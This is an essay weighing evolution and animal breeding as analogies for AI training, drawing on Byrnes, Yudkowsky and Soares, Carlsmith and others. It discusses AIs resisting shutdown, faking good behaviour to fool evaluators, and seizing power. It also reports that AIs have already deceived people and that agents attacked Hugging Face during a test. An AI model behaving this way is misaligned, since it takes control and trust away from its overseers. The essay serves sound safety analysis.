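People now do many things that almost never happened in the environments where humans evolved. Some care intensely about their tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Curiosity evolved because it led people to explore their surroundings, and they now use it to explore imaginary worlds in video games. Some people dislike their evolved drives and take drugs to change them, such as Ozempic for hunger.

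People caused most of these changes themselves. Other animals usually meet new conditions because the climate changes or another species arrives, while humans keep inventing their own. Byrnes thinks Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years. This supports the third premise well and doesn't depend on a single sudden jump.

Byrnes thinks the question of whether Ev would be pleased has no answer. Suppose medicine one day replaces DNA with a similar molecule that can't become cancerous. This is harmless if Ev wanted people to pass on genetic molecules of any kind, but a disaster if she wanted them to pass on DNA, and either aim would have led her to build the same people. The dispute between Yudkowsky's side and writers like Cannell, who count humans as a success for evolution, has the same problem. Unlike evolution, AI developers have wishes, so a surprise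 could be very unwelcome to them.

One objection is that Ev was foolish and could have predicted much of this. Byrnes replies that such things look obvious only afterwards, and that some developers still propose rewards carelessly. Both sides are partly right, because some predictions are much easier than others. Ev could have guessed that people would look for sweeter food, but could hardly have guessed that they would invent video games. Whether developers can predict enough depends on whether broad predictions can rule out the worst outcomes.

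Ev also left her creations alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test an AI, examine its internal activity and watch what it does. Byrnes doubts that tests alone can give much confidence. He says he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still has very little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. He takes supervision more seriously, provided people can keep up with what an AI is doing.

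The story shows that deliberate design doesn't guarantee a predictable result. But it isn't evidence of how likely a bad result is, because Byrnes decided how much Ev could foresee and how long she stayed away.

### Selective breeding

AI companies choose what to train their models on and can discard versions that behave badly. This makes them more like animal breeders than like natural selection. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and where they live, and can favour traits that would never have spread in the wild.

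*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, gives both sides of this comparison. The optimist points to loyal dogs, and expects that if people bred them for both intelligence and friendliness, they would still be roughly friendly when they became cleverer than us. The pessimist answers with breeding that went wrong. Selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae, when the breeders might have expected them to have fewer young. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

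Both are reward hacking rather than misfires, since the animals' conditions hadn't changed. The optimist accepts the examples but thinks a careful breeder could have foreseen the problem. For instance, a breeder who compared whole coops instead of single hens would give bullies no advantage.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer a different argument, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, that natural selection will make AIs selfish. Hendrycks draws on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that selection occurs wherever individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals. Hendrycks thinks that AIs in a competitive market meet these conditions and that the most selfish and ruthless will therefore spread.

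Boudry and Friederich reply that farm animals and pets meet Lewontin's conditions too, yet people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Animals go feral when they escape human control and choose their own mates. People still decide which AIs to copy and release, so AIs are domesticated for now. They agree that selection could make AIs dangerous if AIs began to copy themselves and compete for resources without supervision.

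Domestication can produce dangerous animals, such as dogs bred to fight, and an army might similarly prefer the deadliest AI. Companies might also neglect safety to beat their rivals. Boudry and Friederich point out that air travel and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because customers and regulators demanded it. They admit that AI has a far wider range of uses than either technology and that its makers understand it less well. But breeders managed fairly well for most of history without understanding genetics, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

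This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't address Soares's argument. Soares thinks an AI would resist being switched off because shutdown would interfere with its goals, whether or not selection had made it selfish. Boudry and Friederich say they are not responding to that kind of argument. They also rightly note that an AI would already have to be selfish to fake docility in order to survive selection, so selection for docility can't explain its selfishness. But the AI would be just as dangerous if its selfishness had some other source.

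### How training differs from selection

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that AI training differs greatly from evolution. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they argue that the differences make AIs less likely to care about people. Their critics believe that much the same differences make AI safer. The effect on safety depends on which difference we consider.

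Training is much faster than selection. The human genome's 3 billion DNA letters hold about 6 billion bits, and selection can add only a handful of bits in a generation. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts all of a model's billions of internal numbers after every batch of text. This speed makes lasting misfires less likely, because developers can retrain a model long before a population of mayflies could evolve a better response to solar panels. But developers must first notice the misfire. If an AI gains new abilities faster than people can test them, speed makes an unnoticed misfire more likely.

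Developers can also shape behaviour more directly than selection could. Selection could change what people did only by changing genes, which influenced how brains developed and learned, whereas gradient descent adjusts a model based on its answers. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* adds that selection provided very little feedback, because only the number of surviving copies of a gene counted, while a developer can supply billions of examples of what a model should do. Fewer wrong rules will fit all the examples as their number grows.

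Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their supplement that gradient descent may be less likely than natural selection to produce real care for others. Our ancestors did better if other people saw them as good friends. The genome had no room for detailed instructions on when to fake friendship, so selection sometimes produced people who really cared about their friends, which was simpler. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate patterns, so it is less dependent on simple solutions. It may produce a model that acts like a friend in every training situation without caring about anyone. This account of how friendship evolved is a hypothesis, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent also favours simple solutions to some extent.

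Direct access probably makes misfires less likely in situations close to the training examples, but it gives much less protection elsewhere. The CoinRun agent was also trained directly, and it still learned to run past the coin.

The third difference is that language models learn from human writing. Selection couldn't have given our ancestors a desire to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are early in its training, before developers try to make it honest and helpful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose essay on the book appears below, thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape its motives.

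Byrnes describes a related argument, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge, that knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a plague can still oppose making one, and an AI that learned this attitude from people could apply it to methods nobody has thought of yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model can predict what people will write without sharing their motives. It can imitate a friend without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk. They are right, but a developer who wants an honest model is still better off if the model has already learned what honesty is. On balance, training on human text makes misfires less likely. But models also learn about villains from that text, which may be why narrow training on bad examples can make a model misbehave more widely.

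Oversight makes misfires less likely too, and Soares concedes that people have a better chance than natural selection did because they can foresee problems and adjust training. But oversight also increases the risk that a model will learn to look good instead of being good, because it can fool the people who score it. Evolution had no equivalent risk, since natural selection depends on how many descendants an animal actually leaves, not on anyone's judgment of the animal.

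### Does a safe AI need human motives?

An AI might still behave safely even if training leaves it with strange motives. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, finds it plausible that AIs will have such motives, but he doesn't think this alone would lead to disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a complicated mixture of wants will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. As an invented example, if an AI has 50 wants, each with an independent 5% chance of being open-ended in this way, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An AI with an open-ended want could always use a little more matter and energy, including what people need to live.

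Carlsmith answers that nobody has shown that AIs will have many separate desires, and that even if one desire gave an AI some reason to seize power, other motives could outweigh it. The AI might dislike the methods it would have to use, or the consequences of failing. These motives matter less if seizing power would be easy and certain to succeed, so he also wants developers to limit what an AI can do.

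He thinks the book's argument depends on an unstated assumption that an AI's motives must be exactly right. He accepts this assumption for an AI that would run the world according to its own values, since small errors in those values could have terrible results once the AI pursued them hard enough. But he doesn't want anyone to build such an AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks building those leaves more room for error.

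In Carlsmith's example, one AI cares about honesty, and another cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI may still be honest whenever it matters, just as two honest people can disagree about a few odd cases. He compares it to a program with a somewhat odd idea of cats, which can still recognise nearly all pictures of cats even if the most cat-like picture it could create would look wrong to us.

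The comparison works best if the AI uses honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest plans and choosing among the rest on other grounds. But a filter can also fail if the AI searches hard enough for ways around it. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dishonest but passes the AI's slightly wrong test. An AI that considers a single plan will rarely make this mistake. If it considers 10,000 plans, about ten dishonest ones will pass, and one of those may be the most profitable plan.

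Carlsmith accepts that this is one of the main difficulties. Another is giving each restraint the right weight. An AI that cares too little about honesty will lie when the stakes are high enough, and one that cares too much may be too cautious to be useful. These problems would arise even for an AI with perfectly human concepts, although strange concepts make an AI's behaviour harder to predict.

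Carlsmith's essay weakens the inference from strange motives to catastrophe, which Yudkowsky and Soares most need. But it doesn't establish how reliably an AI with strange motives would refuse to seize power, and Carlsmith says he is open to arguments that even small errors in that restraint would be dangerous.

### The first critical try

Developers can test an AI safely only in situations where it couldn't do much harm. If it later gets a real opportunity to seize power, it has to refuse the first time, because there may be no chance to retrain it. In Carlsmith's account, developers must get the AI to behave well in safe tests, make sure it isn't pretending, and make sure its good behaviour will continue when dangerous options appear.

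Testing has a statistical limit even if the AI is sincere. If it behaves well in all of 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such situations. That still allows about 300 failures in a million situations. The calculation also assumes that real situations resemble the tests, which developers can't take for granted.

In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it was more intelligent and had more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could make an AI more intelligent while it had no dangerous options, train and test it at its new level, and only then give it more freedom. The AI would still face new situations, but its abilities would not be changing at the same time.

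He adds that thorough tests on our ancestors would have shown that they didn't care about fitness for its own sake. Similar tests could reveal an AI's strange motives early, as long as the AI didn't hide them. The plan is reasonable, but it depends on developers knowing which options are dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a contained test.

Carlsmith also complains that pessimists use evidence selectively. If bad behaviour in new situations is evidence that AI is hard to make safe, then good behaviour in them is evidence that it is easier. When he wrote, AIs had already deceived people and resisted attempts to switch them off, but mostly for reasons people could understand, such as completing a task. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. The Hugging Face attack fits his description,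 since the agents seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. It also shows that AIs can do serious damage without a strange long-term goal.

Despite his criticisms, Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives. He hopes that less capable AIs, which would be easier to restrain, can help researchers find a better method before anyone has to rely on such AIs.

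### What a vow adds

Contraception shows that a drive can persist after its usual result has disappeared, while celibacy shows that learned values can override a strong inborn drive for decades. This is true whether or not a monk's celibacy helps his family reproduce. The best examples are adults who chose the vow, not boys whose parents sent them to a monastery.

If an AI's learned values could override its trained tendencies, the result might be good or bad. Suppose developers train an AI to let people switch it off, and it later comes to care deeply about finishing a medical project. It might then override that tendency and resist being switched off, as a monk overrides lust. But if training had left the AI with a strong tendency to please whoever scores its work, coming to value honesty could stop it from cheating. Developers therefore can't judge whether the ability to override tendencies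 would be good or bad without knowing which values the AI is likely to learn.

Soares mostly considers the harmful case, in which an AI's reasoning erodes the restraints its developers gave it. The monk is a counterexample of sorts, because he learned his restraint and it holds even though the drive it opposes persists. Carlsmith's argument depends on an AI having a similar restraint, strong enough to outweigh whatever it could gain by seizing power.

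Monks also get a lot of help in keeping their vow, since they live among people who admire them for it and they have few opportunities to break it. Carlsmith similarly proposes combining good motives with limited options for AI, and the monk's example suggests that a restraint might weaken if the limits were removed. The vow probably also draws strength from another inborn drive, the wish for approval. An AI's learned values may likewise need support from some trained tendency, so developers would have to study which tendencies could support which values.

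Novices who find celibacy unbearable can also leave, and a monastery can survive losing them. But a company that runs a million copies of an AI may need every copy to maintain its restraint.
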